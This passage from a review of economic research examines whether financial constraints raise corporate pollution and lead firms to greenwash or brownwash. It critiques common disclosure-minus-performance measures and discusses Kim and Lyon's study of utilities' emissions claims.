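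Firms that relied heavily on long-term debt stood to benefit most from the programme. Goetz compared firms that relied more on such debt with firms that relied less on it, using data from before 2007 to measure reliance so that the programme could not have influenced it.

He first looked at the Thomson Reuters environmental scores of 1,306 listed firms, which rank each firm against others from 0 to 100. After the programme began, firms with long-term debt dependence one standard deviation higher improved their score by about 1 point more, from an average of 53. The effect is small, but firms with higher and lower dependence had followed similar paths before 2011. Their social and governance scores did not change, which suggests that the firms had not just become better at impressing raters in general.

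Goetz then studied 9,978 plants that together accounted for about half of the country's toxic emissions. Plants whose parent companies relied more on long-term debt cut their releases more after 2011 and were more likely to adopt measures to reduce pollution. In a follow-up, *Financing Conditions and Toxic Emissions*, Goetz (2019) found that cheaper finance especially increased capital-intensive pollution control. This fits the argument that a shortage of money reduces costly environmental action, since companies should not need cheaper debt to adopt inexpensive measures.

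The main doubt is how much the Federal Reserve's programme eased financial constraints. Goetz cites research that found little effect on corporate bond yields overall. But he also cites evidence that firms with more long-term debt issued more bonds and grew faster after the announcement, so the programme probably helped them even if it did little for the average company.

*Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) used state laws that made lending safer. When an American company goes bankrupt, a court normally stops its lenders from seizing collateral while the company reorganises. A company can avoid this by selling an asset to a separate legal entity, which then borrows against it. But a judge may decide that the sale was really a loan, and the lender then has to wait like the company's other lenders. Between 1997 and 2005, seven states passed laws that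 made such decisions less likely, which raised the value of the collateral to lenders.

Firms incorporated in those states cut toxic releases by 20.8% per plant compared with firms incorporated elsewhere. The fall began in the third year after the law, which is plausible if firms had to order and install equipment. It was larger among firms that had previously had trouble borrowing. A boom around the factories is unlikely to explain the fall, because the laws applied based on where a company was incorporated, not where its factories were. However, a federal court overrode the Texas law in 2003, so lenders may not have relied fully on the later laws.

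### Carbon emissions and green investment in other countries

Toxic chemicals are heavily regulated in the United States, while many countries place few limits on carbon dioxide. In *Corporate Decarbonization under Financial Constraints*, Ng, Wang and Yu (2023) found that among firms in 51 countries from 2005 to 2018, those that were more financially constrained emitted more carbon, both in total and relative to their size, and were less likely to adopt measures to reduce emissions.

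Ng and colleagues tested whether the shortage caused the emissions by comparing firms before and after three events that made finance harder to get: downgrades of a country's credit rating, the rise in borrowing costs during the 2008 financial crisis, and jumps in the oil price. The results supported a causal effect.

These events isolate the effect of a money shortage less well than the ones Xu and Kim used. A jump in the oil price changes how much fuel a firm wants to burn, whatever its finances. A government whose credit rating has fallen may also cut its spending on environmental inspectors. But a financial crisis usually reduces production, which should lower emissions, so an increase despite this makes the result from 2008 more persuasive.

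*The role of financing constraints and environmental policy on green investment* (Costa, Demmou and colleagues, 2024) covers investment by nearly 7,000 large listed firms in 33 countries between 2004 and 2020. A firm counted as constrained in a given year if it was in the most constrained quarter of its industry. In an average year about 32% of firms reported environmental investment, and being constrained lowered the chance that a firm did so by about 2.5 percentage points, or 8% of the average.

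The estimate was similar on all four measures of constraint, from 2.3 to 2.8 points. It was less stable in other checks. When Costa and colleagues classed a third of firms as constrained instead of a quarter, the effect of high debt fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The study also looked at the financial crisis, when firms with a lot of short-term debt had to renew their loans just as borrowing became expensive. In 2009, these firms were 8.6 percentage points less likely to report environmental investment. But when the study compared each firm only with itself over time, the drop shrank to 5.9 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The drop had mostly disappeared by 2011. The crisis therefore adds only weak evidence that a shortage of money reduces environmental investment.

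A larger problem is that the outcome measures only whether a company "reports on" making environmental investments. The true fall in investment is larger than 2.5 points if constrained firms exaggerate, and smaller if they have merely stopped paying people to write environmental reports. However, the study also found higher carbon emissions relative to revenue at constrained firms, which is harder to explain by a change in reporting.

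Costa and colleagues compared green investment with investment of all kinds, as Hong and colleagues had done with goodness. Financial constraint was associated with a fall of about 20% in green investment and 15% in total investment. The 20% estimate is too imprecise to show by itself that green investment fell more, but a case study of Portuguese firms in an earlier version of the paper found green investment significantly more sensitive to constraint. Together, the results weakly suggest that constrained firms cut environmental spending more than other spending, which matters for the argument that they replace action with talk.

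### How regulation changes the effect

A shortage of money should be less likely to stop environmental spending when the likely penalty for polluting is higher. In the earlier example, the paper mill with a temporary shortage cancelled its $10 million treatment plant if its shadow cost of funds was above 10%. If stricter enforcement raised the plant's savings from $11 million to $15 million, the mill would cancel only if its shadow cost was above 50%.

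But if enforcement were so lax that the plant saved only $9 million, the mill would not build it even with plenty of money. Weak enforcement should therefore increase the effect of a shortage only up to a point, because where nobody punishes pollution, both rich and poor firms have little financial reason to prevent it.

Xu and Kim find that financial constraints raise toxic releases more when enforcement and outside monitoring are weak. Small polluters respond much more than large ones, probably because the Environmental Protection Agency concentrates on large polluters. A small plant can therefore cut back on treatment with less risk of an inspector noticing. Small plants may also differ in other ways, such as having older equipment, so the effect of size may not be due to scrutiny alone.

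A comparison between places supports the same conclusion. The agency monitors plants more closely in "non-attainment" areas, where the air fails national standards. Xu and Kim found that firms in these areas release 30% less than firms elsewhere, and that companies move money to plants there while cutting abatement where the rules are looser. A company that is short of money can thus keep its closely watched plants clean by cutting abatement at its other plants.

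Goetz's results are harder to fit into this account. When debt became cheaper, companies concentrated new pollution control on plants that had already violated regulations or stood in areas where the air was getting worse. If constrained firms had already been protecting their most closely watched plants, the new money should have gone to the others. One possible explanation is that this protection had failed at plants with recent violations, so they still needed money for repairs. Goetz also found that only capital-intensive measures helped firms return to compliance, which would explain why they had to wait for the money.

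The effect of financial constraints on carbon emissions seems to depend on the type of environmental policy as well as its strictness. Ng and colleagues found that constraints raised emissions less in countries with strict environmental laws, but that government support for green investment did not change the effect. They argue that a constrained firm puts near-term profit ahead of projects that mostly benefit the public, even when the government helps to pay. With a partial subsidy, the firm must also still raise the rest of the money.

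Costa and colleagues also found no benefit from support for green technology. But in their data, regulations that do not work through prices had no effect either. Only market-based policies, such as taxes on pollution, reduced the effect of financial constraint. Their estimates imply the following effects on the chance that a firm reports green investment.

| Strictness of market-based policy | Effect of being constrained |
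|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | −4.7 percentage points |
| Middle (median) | −2.9 percentage points |
| High (90th percentile) | +1.4 percentage points |

The positive figure in the last row is best read as no effect, because it comes from extending a straight line to the edge of the data. A tax on pollution might work better than other rules because, unlike a rule enforced by occasional fines, it charges the firm immediately for every tonne, so cutting pollution saves cash while cash is scarce.

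The findings on other kinds of regulation may conflict because one study measured emissions and the other measured reported investment. A firm can obey an emissions limit by producing less or running old equipment properly, without making a green investment.

*Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate Environmental Performance* finds that the effect of government assistance depends on whether it comes as a loan or a subsidy, and its results are consistent with green loans helping polluting firms to improve. A loan would directly solve the problem of a firm that has a worthwhile project but no lender.

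However, constrained firms that appear to comply with strict rules in one place may have moved their pollution elsewhere. Ng and colleagues found that constrained multinationals avoid strict national rules by moving polluting activities to subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules, which purely domestic firms cannot do. They also cite a study of 511 listed American firms by Bartram and colleagues, in which constrained firms moved polluting operations to parts of the United States with lower standards.

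### Easier credit and higher output

Easier credit might also increase pollution, because a company may use a loan to open another production line or avoid closing one. Total emissions are output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If easier credit raises output by 10% and pays for equipment that cuts emissions per unit by 20%, total emissions fall by 12%. If the equipment cuts emissions per unit by only 5%, total emissions rise by 4.5%.

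The finding that total releases fell when credit eased holds despite this objection. If output rose at the same time, releases per unit of output must have fallen by a larger percentage than total releases. The objection would be stronger if releases had fallen because firms used the money to close factories or move production abroad.

Gong and Wang found no significant change in production growth after the state laws, while emissions relative to production fell. Firms also spent more on abatement and obtained more green technology patents. Goetz adjusted for the number of employees at each plant and still found that releases fell.

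Gong and Wang cite one study with the opposite result. Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that firms release more toxic chemicals, and pollute more intensively, after they issue debt. But firms choose when to borrow, often because they plan to expand. The state laws changed how easily a firm could borrow regardless of its plans, so they provide better evidence of the effect of easier credit.

In *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean*, Kapetanios, Ongena and colleagues (2026) followed 7,447 American manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2023. Pollution releases grew faster at plants whose parent companies had higher sales, and more slowly at plants whose parents invested more relative to their existing capital. The investment figure covers all capital spending because companies rarely separate out the part that reduces pollution. Higher investment was associated with slower growth in releases in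 machinery but faster growth in printing, perhaps because printers were adding capacity.

Kapetanios and colleagues also tried to establish whether investment caused the reduction. They looked for changes in investment that came from bond market conditions, but the link was too weak to determine even the direction of the effect, so their results are associations. *Network Effects in Corporate Emissions* (2026) explains that such associations can mislead because regulation, demand and energy prices affect both a firm's emissions and its finances.

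Even if a shortage of money clearly increases pollution, it may not do so by making firms cancel abatement. Andersen (2014), in *Essays on Financial Market Imperfections and the Environment*, argues that constrained firms buy too many physical assets, such as machinery, because lenders accept them as collateral, and that this makes production dirtier. Such a firm could pollute more without cancelling any abatement. Both explanations may be true, but only cancelled abatement fits the argument that firms give up environmental action because they cannot afford it. The cuts in abatement spending that Xu and Kim report, and the new pollution controls in Goetz's data, suggest that cancelled abatement explains at least part of the effect.

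None of these results shows that firms lied, because the studies compare firms' finances with their conduct without checking whether that conduct matched their claims. The American figures also depend on plants reporting their own releases with reasonable honesty. Goetz tested this with air-quality monitors, which the plants do not control, and found that pollution fell more in areas where plants belonged to firms with more long-term debt.

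## Do financially constrained firms claim more than they do?

Several studies find a wider gap between disclosure and performance at financially constrained firms. But this gap is a poor measure of false claims, and some of the studies identify constrained firms by their debt, or by an index dominated by debt. The most direct evidence that constrained firms mislead people comes from official records of environmental fines, which show firms keeping quiet about bad news more than boasting.

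### How the standard score works

Most researchers who compare what firms say with what they do subtract one rating from another. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, did this for 1,925 large companies from 2012 to 2016. They measured what firms say with Bloomberg's ESG disclosure score, which runs from 0.1 to 100 and depends on how many items a firm reports, such as energy use, hazardous waste and workplace accidents. They measured what firms do with performance scores from Asset4, a Thomson Reuters database, which run from 0 to 100.

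The average company scored 33 for disclosure and 58 for performance, so subtracting the raw scores would make almost every firm look modest. Yu and colleagues therefore put both scores on the same scale before subtracting:

gap = (disclosure − average disclosure) / standard deviation of disclosure − (performance − average performance) / standard deviation of performance

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for disclosure and 20 for performance. A cement company that scores 45 for disclosure and 52 for performance is 1.2 standard deviations above the average for disclosure and 0.3 below the average for performance. Its gap is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5. The standard deviation of the gap in Yu and colleagues' data was 0.79, so this gap would be nearly two standard deviations wider than the average firm's.

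The cement company may have made no false claims. Bloomberg gives a firm credit for reporting a figure, whether good or bad. If the company reports high dust emissions and a rise in accidents, its disclosure score goes up and its gap widens. A rival that advertises its one clean kiln and withholds everything else gets a lower disclosure score and a smaller gap, even though it is the greenwasher in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

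The score also covers social matters and governance, which can outweigh the environmental part. Yu and colleagues suggest that Japanese and South Korean firms may be more likely to greenwash, because they disclose a lot but have low performance scores. Much of the low performance comes from governance, where Japanese firms averaged 11 out of 100, compared with 51 for the whole sample. A Japanese steelmaker with accurate emissions figures could therefore count as a greenwasher because of how its board works.

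The scale is also relative, in that a positive gap means a firm ranks higher among its peers for disclosure than for performance. Roughly half of all firms will therefore have a positive gap whether every firm exaggerates or none does.

Subtracting one score from the other also magnifies the effect of errors in them. Firms that disclose more usually perform better, and the spread of the gap in Yu and colleagues' data implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores. Subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common and leaves their errors in the gap. If random error made up 15% of the variation in each score, it would make up half of the variation in the gap.

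### Large companies in 47 countries and territories

Zhang (2022), in *Are Firms Motivated to Greenwash by Financial Constraints?*, used a score of this kind for large companies in 47 countries and territories. The study treats financial constraint as a cause of greenwashing in its own right and concludes that it does motivate firms to greenwash, a result that held for several measures of constraint. Zhang also argues that banks and other intermediaries can reduce greenwashing by making it easier for firms to raise money, and that heavily indebted firms may greenwash more because they are under more financial pressure.

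Yu and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about the argument on debt, because they also studied large companies in 47 countries and territories. Their main question was whether scrutiny deters greenwashing, but they controlled for debt and liquid assets in their 24 main regressions. Liquid assets were not statistically significantly related to the gap in any of them. Debt was significantly related to it in only three, and in those the more indebted firms had smaller gaps.

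This does not refute Zhang, since neither debt nor liquid assets measures constraint directly. A company may have a lot of debt because lenders trust it. But if pressure from debt were a strong cause of greenwashing among large companies, some sign of it should have appeared in such similar data.

Many of these companies may also not have been constrained. A company has to be large to enter a sample like this, and most large listed companies can sell bonds or shares. In Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's tax test, listed American firms that the usual indices classed as constrained had no visible trouble borrowing. Because an index only ranks companies, it will sort even a sample of rich ones into "more constrained" and "less constrained" halves.

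If few firms in a sample are truly constrained, an effect of constraint should be hard to detect. A clear result could then mean that the effect is strong even when constraint is mild, or that the index is picking up something else, such as fast growth. But the sample covers 47 countries and territories, and in some of them even a large company may struggle to raise money. Some large companies also have junk-rated bonds, and firms with such bonds behaved as though constrained in the tax test. The argument would be more convincing if the effect were concentrated among those companies.

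Even a reliable link between constraint and the gap would not show that constrained firms disclose more. Xu and Kim's work on toxic releases suggests that constrained firms perform worse, and Ng and colleagues found the same for carbon. Suppose that constraint and performance have a correlation of −0.3, that firms disclose according to how well they perform, with a correlation of 0.7, and that their finances have no separate influence on what they disclose. Constraint would then be related to each score as follows.

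| | Correlation with financial constraint |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.30 |
| Disclosure | −0.21 |
| Gap (disclosure minus performance) | +0.12 |

In this example, constrained firms disclose less than other firms, but a researcher looking only at the gap between disclosure and performance would conclude that they greenwash more. To test whether constrained firms say more, a study has to report disclosure and performance separately or measure what firms say in another way.

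### Fines that firms did not disclose

In *Financial constraints and corporate greenwashing strategies in China*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked whether listed companies had disclosed the environmental penalties that Chinese authorities imposed on them in 2017 and 2018. The companies had disclosed only 13.6% of the penalties. Those with more debt were more likely to conceal their environmental record, and Xia and colleagues conclude that companies did so mainly because they would need investment and finance in the future.

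Leaving out a fine is much closer to misleading people than a gap between two ratings is. The firm knows about the fine, and omitting it gives investors a better impression than the firm deserves. Such an omission also fits the theory that a firm about to raise money has more reason to hide bad news.

The disclosure-minus-performance score could miss this behaviour, or even make the firm look better for it. If the cement company stops reporting its fines, it reports fewer items, so its disclosure score falls or stays the same. The gap between the two scores doesn't widen unless a rating agency finds the fines and lowers the company's performance score.

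Xia and colleagues' result still has weaknesses as evidence about financial constraint. High debt is only a rough sign of constraint, and indebted firms may differ in other ways, such as having older factories or weaker boards. Some of the fines may have been too small for investors to care about. The study is about concealment, so it does not show that indebted firms make more green claims.

*Strategic Environmental Deception*, by contrast, analyses conference calls and finds a stronger link between pollution and deceptive wording among unconstrained firms. The two studies cover different countries and different kinds of deception. A firm short of money might hide a fine because lenders would react to it, while a richer firm might have more use for a green image. Neither study settles whether a shortage of money leads firms to exaggerate.

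### Investor attention and short-sighted managers

Recent studies more often treat financial constraint as a condition that strengthens another cause of greenwashing. In *Retail investor attention*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked how Chinese listed firms respond when ordinary investors take an interest in them. These investors hold a large share of the Chinese market and have less time and expertise than professionals to check firms' claims.

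The study used 10,403 yearly observations of firms from 2011 to 2022. It measured attention by the number of searches for a firm on Baidu, China's main search engine, and greenwashing by the gap between Bloomberg's disclosure score and a Chinese performance rating. It compared each firm with itself over time, which removed the influence of firm traits that stay the same.

Li and colleagues did report disclosure and performance separately. The gap widened because disclosure rose with attention, while performance did not change significantly. The increase in disclosure was small. A rise of one standard deviation in attention, which is nearly four times as many searches, was associated with an increase of about half a point on Bloomberg's 100-point disclosure scale.

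They then split the sample in several ways. The next table converts their estimates into the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in attention, as a percentage of the gap's standard deviation in the whole sample.

| Firms | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| All | 5.8% |
| Less constrained half | 3.6% (not significant) |
| More constrained half | 14.6% |
| Managers write more about the future | 2.2% (not significant) |
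| Managers write less about the future | 11.6% |
| Followed by more financial analysts | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Followed by fewer financial analysts | 10.9% |

The study finds that when attention rises, the more constrained half of firms responds more than the less constrained half. This fits the theory that talk is worth more to a firm that needs money. But the study tested the effect of rising attention, not the effect of a firm's finances getting worse.

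Li and colleagues also compared the two halves only on the gap between disclosure and performance. They reported separate results for disclosure and performance only for all firms together, so the gap could have widened more at constrained firms because of more disclosure, worse performance or both.

They identified constrained firms with the Kaplan-Zingales index, which mostly selects firms with a lot of debt. In their data, firms with more debt or lower profits also had wider gaps, regardless of attention. The debt result disagrees with Yu and colleagues' international results. One possible reason is that many Chinese firms depend on short-term loans, as Li and colleagues point out, so the same amount of debt may put them under more pressure.

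There is some doubt about whether attention was the cause, because a firm might publicise its green efforts in order to attract attention. To address this, Li and colleagues used online platforms that the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges opened for investors to question companies. Firms that had received questions had gaps about 12% of a standard deviation wider. However, investors may well choose to question firms that have just made a bold announcement. A second check, based on attention to other firms in the same industry, gave a result significant only at the 10% level.

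*Managerial myopia, technological innovation, and greenwashing* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, finds a similar role for financing constraints. It used 7,428 observations from 2012 to 2022 and measured managers' short-sightedness from their discussion of the business in company reports. Firms with more short-sighted managers greenwashed more, and financing constraints strengthened this relationship. Part of the effect came through technological innovation, which suggests that these firms were doing less, whether or not they were also claiming more.

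Here too, the cause under study was the managers' outlook, and financial constraint only strengthened its effect. In practice, outlook and constraint are hard to separate. A firm that may soon run out of cash has good reason to write about the next few months, so a text measure could class its managers as short-sighted when the firm just lacks money. In theory, short-sightedness and constraint also both make a dollar today count for more than a dollar later.

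### Whether greenwashing makes finance dearer

If lenders distrust firms that exaggerate, greenwashing may cause financial constraint instead of resulting from it. Taddeo, Regoli and colleagues (2026), in *Green Talk, Costly Walk*, looked for this in the borrowing costs of 411 companies in the S&P 500 from 2014 to 2023. Their statistical model splits the disclosure-minus-performance gap into two parts:

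cost of debt = W × (the firm's gap in a year − its own average gap) + B × (its own average gap) + other factors

W shows whether a firm pays more after a year when its gap was wider than usual. B shows whether firms with a wider average gap pay more than other firms. The other factors include size, profitability, sales growth, debt, industry and year.

B was 0.091, so a firm whose average gap was one unit wider paid 0.091 percentage points more for its debt after tax. W was slightly negative and not statistically significant. If the cement company with a gap of 1.5 had $1 billion of debt, it would pay about $1.4 million a year more than a similar firm with no gap. This penalty is small compared with the study's average cost of debt, about 2.5%, and is unlikely to turn a healthy company into a constrained one.

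Taddeo and colleagues interpret the result as a penalty for a lasting reputation, which a single year of better or worse behaviour does not change. That is possible, but the result for W weakens the case that greenwashing raises borrowing costs. The margin of error around W rules out an effect close to the size of B. If a wider gap made lenders charge more, firms should have paid more after their gap widened, unless lenders take much longer than a year to react.

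The difference between firms would also appear if expensive finance led firms to greenwash, or if bad management caused both. Taddeo and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching firms with wide gaps to others of similar size, profitability, growth and debt, and the result held. But matching cannot account for unmeasured factors, such as management quality.

The study uses Bloomberg's estimate of each firm's cost of debt, not the interest the firm actually paid. Bloomberg bases the estimate on government bond rates and the extra yield that investors demand from firms with a given credit rating, and it assumes a rating for firms that have none. The estimate might therefore miss some changes in how lenders view a particular firm. But it did rise when a firm took on more debt or became less profitable, so it captures at least some changes within a firm.

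Taddeo and colleagues' models include only the gap between disclosure and performance, not the two separately, so lenders may simply charge poor performers more and ignore what they say. Smith School of Business' *The High Cost of Looking Green*, however, presents the higher borrowing cost as a sign that lenders pay attention to whether claims match performance.

Suppose lenders ignore disclosure and charge 0.18 percentage points more for each standard deviation of worse performance. Leaving aside other factors, a study that uses only the gap between disclosure and performance will still report a penalty of 0.09 percentage points for each unit of "greenwashing", about what Taddeo and colleagues found. To show that lenders punish exaggeration, a study would have to find that among firms with equally poor performance, those that make more green claims pay more to borrow.

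Lujie Chen's *Greenwashing erodes resilience* (Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, 2026), a study of listed Chinese manufacturers from 2017 to 2023, makes the stronger claim that greenwashing made firms less able to withstand shocks, partly because inconsistent disclosure made investors and lenders distrustful and finance more expensive. The study also linked greenwashing to the quick ratio, which compares a firm's cash and other easily sold assets with its short-term debts, and suggests that firms use up these reserves dealing with outside scrutiny. The harm was greater where regulation was stricter or investors were more attentive.

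Chen measured resilience by changes in productivity, an indirect measure of whether a firm can survive a shock. The study used double machine learning, which adjusts for many measured differences between firms without assuming their effects are linear. Like matching, it cannot account for unmeasured differences, and it does not by itself show whether greenwashing or the fall in productivity came first. A manufacturer that had already lost access to credit might have both greenwashed and become less productive as a result.

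Chen's findings are also hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, who found that greenwashing was associated with higher profits the following year at firms that attracted a lot of attention. The improvement was about 0.3 percentage points of assets for a one-standard-deviation wider gap, with no significant change at firms that attracted little attention. In Chen's study, more attention made the consequences worse. Profits and productivity are different outcomes, and a misleading report could raise a firm's sales for a year while its productivity lagged. But neither study follows firms for long enough after they greenwash to show whether an early gain turns into a later loss.

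### Telling the two directions apart

Firms that make real environmental efforts seem to have easier access to finance. *Environmental Performance and Financial Constraints in Emerging Markets* covers more than 8,500 yearly observations of firms in 24 countries from 2003 to 2020. Firms with better environmental performance, especially on carbon emissions, were less financially constrained. The result held with another measure of constraint and after checks for reverse causation and similar problems.

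This fits the idea that investors reward good conduct, and it is compatible with a penalty for greenwashing. It also means that poor performance could both make finance harder to get and widen the gap between a firm's claims and its performance, so that the firm looks like a constrained greenwasher without having made any new claims. The experiments with tax cuts and state lending laws show that money also affects conduct, so finance and performance probably affect each other, and neither effect requires firms to change what they claim.

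Timing gives limited evidence about whether greenwashing causes financial constraints or results from them. If firms start to exaggerate their environmental record only after money becomes tight, greenwashing is unlikely to have caused the shortage. But managers can see a shortage coming, and a firm that expects to need a loan next year may start to exaggerate now. Its claims would then rise before its borrowing costs, even though the expected shortage was the cause.

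Outside events provide a better test, because the two explanations predict different results.

| Event | If a shortage of money causes exaggeration | If exaggeration makes finance dearer |
|---|---|---|
| A tax cut gives some firms a windfall | They exaggerate less than before | The windfall does not change how much they exaggerate |
| A regulator publishes measurements that expose false claims | Exposure does not change what firms pay to borrow | Exposed firms pay more to borrow |

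Both patterns could appear, since a shortage of money might lead a firm to exaggerate and exposure might then make the shortage worse.

To test the effect of a windfall, researchers would have to measure claims separately from conduct, because a firm that cleaned up would narrow the gap between the two even if its claims didn't change. The three events that Xu and Kim used would suit this test if combined with a record of what firms said, such as the conference calls.

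Measurements that expose a false environmental claim also reveal that the firm pollutes, and lenders may react only to the pollution. To separate the two effects, a study could compare firms that pollute equally, some of which had claimed to be clean and some of which had made no claim. If lenders raised interest rates more for the firms that had made the claim, they would be penalizing the false claim as well as any pollution.

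A government subsidy for the interest on green loans would be a less useful event to study than a windfall. Only firms that take on a green project would get the cheaper loans, so the subsidy would also lower the cost of those projects. If subsidised firms then did more, the reason could be that they had been short of money or that green projects had become cheaper. The subsidy might even increase green claims, because a firm could describe an ordinary new boiler as a green investment to qualify.

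## Low profits, rapid growth and the direction of the misstatement

Low profits can lead a firm to understate its environmental record as well as to exaggerate it. Among American electric utilities between 1995 and 2003, less profitable utilities tended to overstate their emissions cuts where the state protected their returns, and to understate them where they had to compete. Growing utilities tended to overstate their cuts. This evidence deserves particular weight because it comes from comparing each firm's claim with a certified record of what the firm did, rather than from subtracting one rating from another.

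### Claims checked against fuel records

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, made 396 yearly comparisons for 54 utilities. The utilities' claims came from a voluntary US Department of Energy registry, where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. The department advertised good publicity and better relations with regulators as benefits of joining.

The registry's rules were loose because the department wanted many firms to take part. A utility could report on the whole company or only on projects it chose. It could measure its emission cuts against a past year or a hypothetical level, and count either total emissions or emissions per unit of output.

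Kim and Lyon calculated the actual cuts from the fuel use that each utility reported to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer has to certify this filing, an independent accountant has to confirm it, and false figures can bring heavy penalties for the officer and the company. There was no workable way to capture carbon from power plants at the time, so the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air. By Kim and Lyon's figures, natural gas releases 56% as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same heat, so the filings also reflect the effect of switching fuels.

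Their measure is

(R − A) / R,

where R is the reduction that a utility reported and A is the reduction it achieved. A positive score means that the utility overstated its cut, and a negative score means that it understated the cut, or brownwashed. The following utilities are invented.

| | Reported cut (tonnes) | Actual cut (tonnes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates | 500,000 | 300,000 | +40% |
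| Understates | 500,000 | 700,000 | −40% |
| Reports a cut while emissions rise | 500,000 | −250,000 | +150% |

The formula scores errors of the same size differently depending on their direction. A utility that cut 500,000 tonnes but reported only 300,000 would score −67%, although its error would be the same 200,000 tonnes as that of the first utility in the table. A utility that reports nothing gets no score. Kim and Lyon point out that utilities outside the registry were more likely to be shrinking, and that they understated their improvements by staying silent, so the data probably exclude some brownwashing.

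The average score was 2.5% and scores near zero were the most common, so the typical utility reported fairly accurately. But the standard deviation was 54 percentage points, which means many utilities misreported by a wide margin in one direction or the other.

### Growing utilities

Kim and Lyon compared each utility with itself over time and found that it overstated its cuts more in years when its electricity output grew faster. The effect was weaker where there was outside scrutiny. Growth raised the score by 63.2 points in a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, and by 22.6 points in a state with average membership, about 1.7 people per thousand.

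Kim and Lyon describe these as the effects of one percentage point of growth, but they report an average growth rate of 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.170. Those figures look like fractions, so the effects are almost certainly for 100 points of growth. A utility that grew 17 points faster would then overstate by about 11 points more in a state without Sierra Club members and 4 points more in a state with average membership. In a state with membership one standard deviation above the average, the effect disappears.

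Two other measures of scrutiny gave similar results. Growth had less effect in states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental laws, and in states that took more enforcement actions against polluters.

Because the rules are loose, the growth result may not reflect an intent to mislead. Suppose a utility makes its plants more efficient, which saves 500,000 tonnes, but also generates more electricity, which adds 750,000. It can report the efficiency project accurately and within the rules and still score +150%, because its total emissions rose. Growth would then raise its score even if its report stayed the same. Kim and Lyon's models include the change in each utility's emissions, which should remove part of this effect, and the change in emissions had no significant relationship with the score. Their data still cannot show whether a growing utility chose its projects in order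 to mislead.

Kim and Lyon's own explanation is that growing utilities need permits. A utility needs an air pollution permit each time it builds or modifies a plant, and local groups can object. Kim and Lyon cite Decker (2003), which found that regulators make these permits easier to get for firms that have taken voluntary steps to improve their environmental performance. A good entry in a government registry is therefore worth more to a utility that is about to expand.

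If permits are the reason, a utility's own growth should matter, but not its growth relative to other utilities. Kim and Lyon report that relative growth was mostly insignificant, and count this in favour of their explanation. But a utility's own growth was not significant either in the version of the model they used for this test, so the test provides little evidence about which kind of growth matters.

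The growth result also makes the evidence on financial constraint harder to interpret, because growing firms that the usual indices class as constrained may greenwash to get permits, not because they lack money. But growing utilities have to pay for new plants, and Kim and Lyon did not measure how easily the utilities could raise the money, so some may have been trying to impress lenders as well as regulators.

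### Low profits with and without competition

In a regulated electricity market, regulators set the return a utility may earn on its investments. Several states opened their retail markets to competition in the late 1990s, which ended the guarantee of a fair return. Of the 54 utilities, 22 operated in at least one of these states.

Kim and Lyon's main estimates imply the following scores, in percentage points relative to a regulated utility that breaks even. A negative number means less overstatement or more understatement.

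| | Breaks even | Earns $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 0 | −5.5 |
| Deregulated | −19.1 | −11.3 |

Deregulated utilities understated more at both levels of profit. Among them, each $1 billion decrease in net income was associated with 15.7 points more understatement. But these firms earned $166 million on average, and a decrease of one standard deviation, or $288 million, was associated with only 4.5 points more.

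Estimates are far larger in another version of the model, which allows the effect of profits to vary with Sierra Club membership. Kim and Lyon put the effect of a $1 billion fall in profits in a deregulated state at 188.1 points with no members and 133.4 points with average membership. Including the separate effect of profits on all utilities lowers these figures to about 177 and 123, but even 123 is nearly eight times the estimate of 15.7. Two terms in the model have a correlation of 0.92, so small changes in the data can move both of their estimates a long way. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

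In regulated states, lower profits went with more overstatement, the opposite of the pattern in deregulated states. This result looks reliable. It appears in all eight models that allow the effect to differ between regulated and deregulated states, at 10 to 12 points per $1 billion, and is statistically significant in each. It also appears in all ten models that measure a utility's profits relative to those of other utilities, and is significant in seven. The five models that do not separate the two kinds of state show almost no effect of profits because the opposite effects cancel out, so a study that pooled all the utilities could easily have concluded that profits do not matter.

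Kim and Lyon predicted only the result for deregulated states. The result for regulated states may arise because a utility with falling profits depends on officials to let it earn more, so it has an extra reason to please them.

Deregulation might also have changed the scores without changing anyone's motives. If a utility sold a coal plant, its emissions would fall sharply, but it might reasonably decide not to report the sale as a reduction. It would then score as an understater. Kim and Lyon adjust for changes in output and for mergers, which should deal with some of these cases but perhaps not all.

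Neither result is direct evidence about financial constraint. A regulated utility with low profits may still borrow cheaply because lenders expect the authorities to protect its returns. Competition weakens that protection, so a deregulated utility with low profits is more likely to be short of money. If so, the utilities closest to financial constraint in this study were the ones that understated their cuts, whereas the theory that firms use cheap talk as a substitute for action predicts the opposite.

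### Why a firm would hide its achievements

Kim and Lyon argue that a firm shapes its claims for whichever group matters most to it at the time. As Lyon puts it in University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Regulators matter most to a utility that needs permits, while shareholders matter most to one that has lost its guaranteed return, especially when profits are low. Shareholders may suspect that managers are spending the firm's money on good causes.

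Some evidence suggests that shareholders disliked environmental spending. Kim and Lyon cite a 2010 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which share prices fell by 0.95% on average after firms announced voluntary emissions cuts. In a 2011 study by Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, share prices fell by about 1% when firms announced cuts or joined a government climate programme. A utility with impatient shareholders could therefore have had good reason to keep quiet about a real cut.

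*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* offers a different explanation, in which companies keep quiet about good work because publicity attracts critics. It compares the internal sustainability work of 1,512 companies around the world from 2003 to 2022 with what they communicated. Companies that did more also communicated more, up to a point, but the most active companies communicated less.

The paper attributes this pattern to fear for a company's reputation, but its formal model supports a milder reading. In the model, publicity costs money and makes an outside check more likely. A check can go badly even for a well-run company, but on average it improves that company's reputation. Companies with a long record of good work say little because investors already think well of them, so they have little to gain from publicity.

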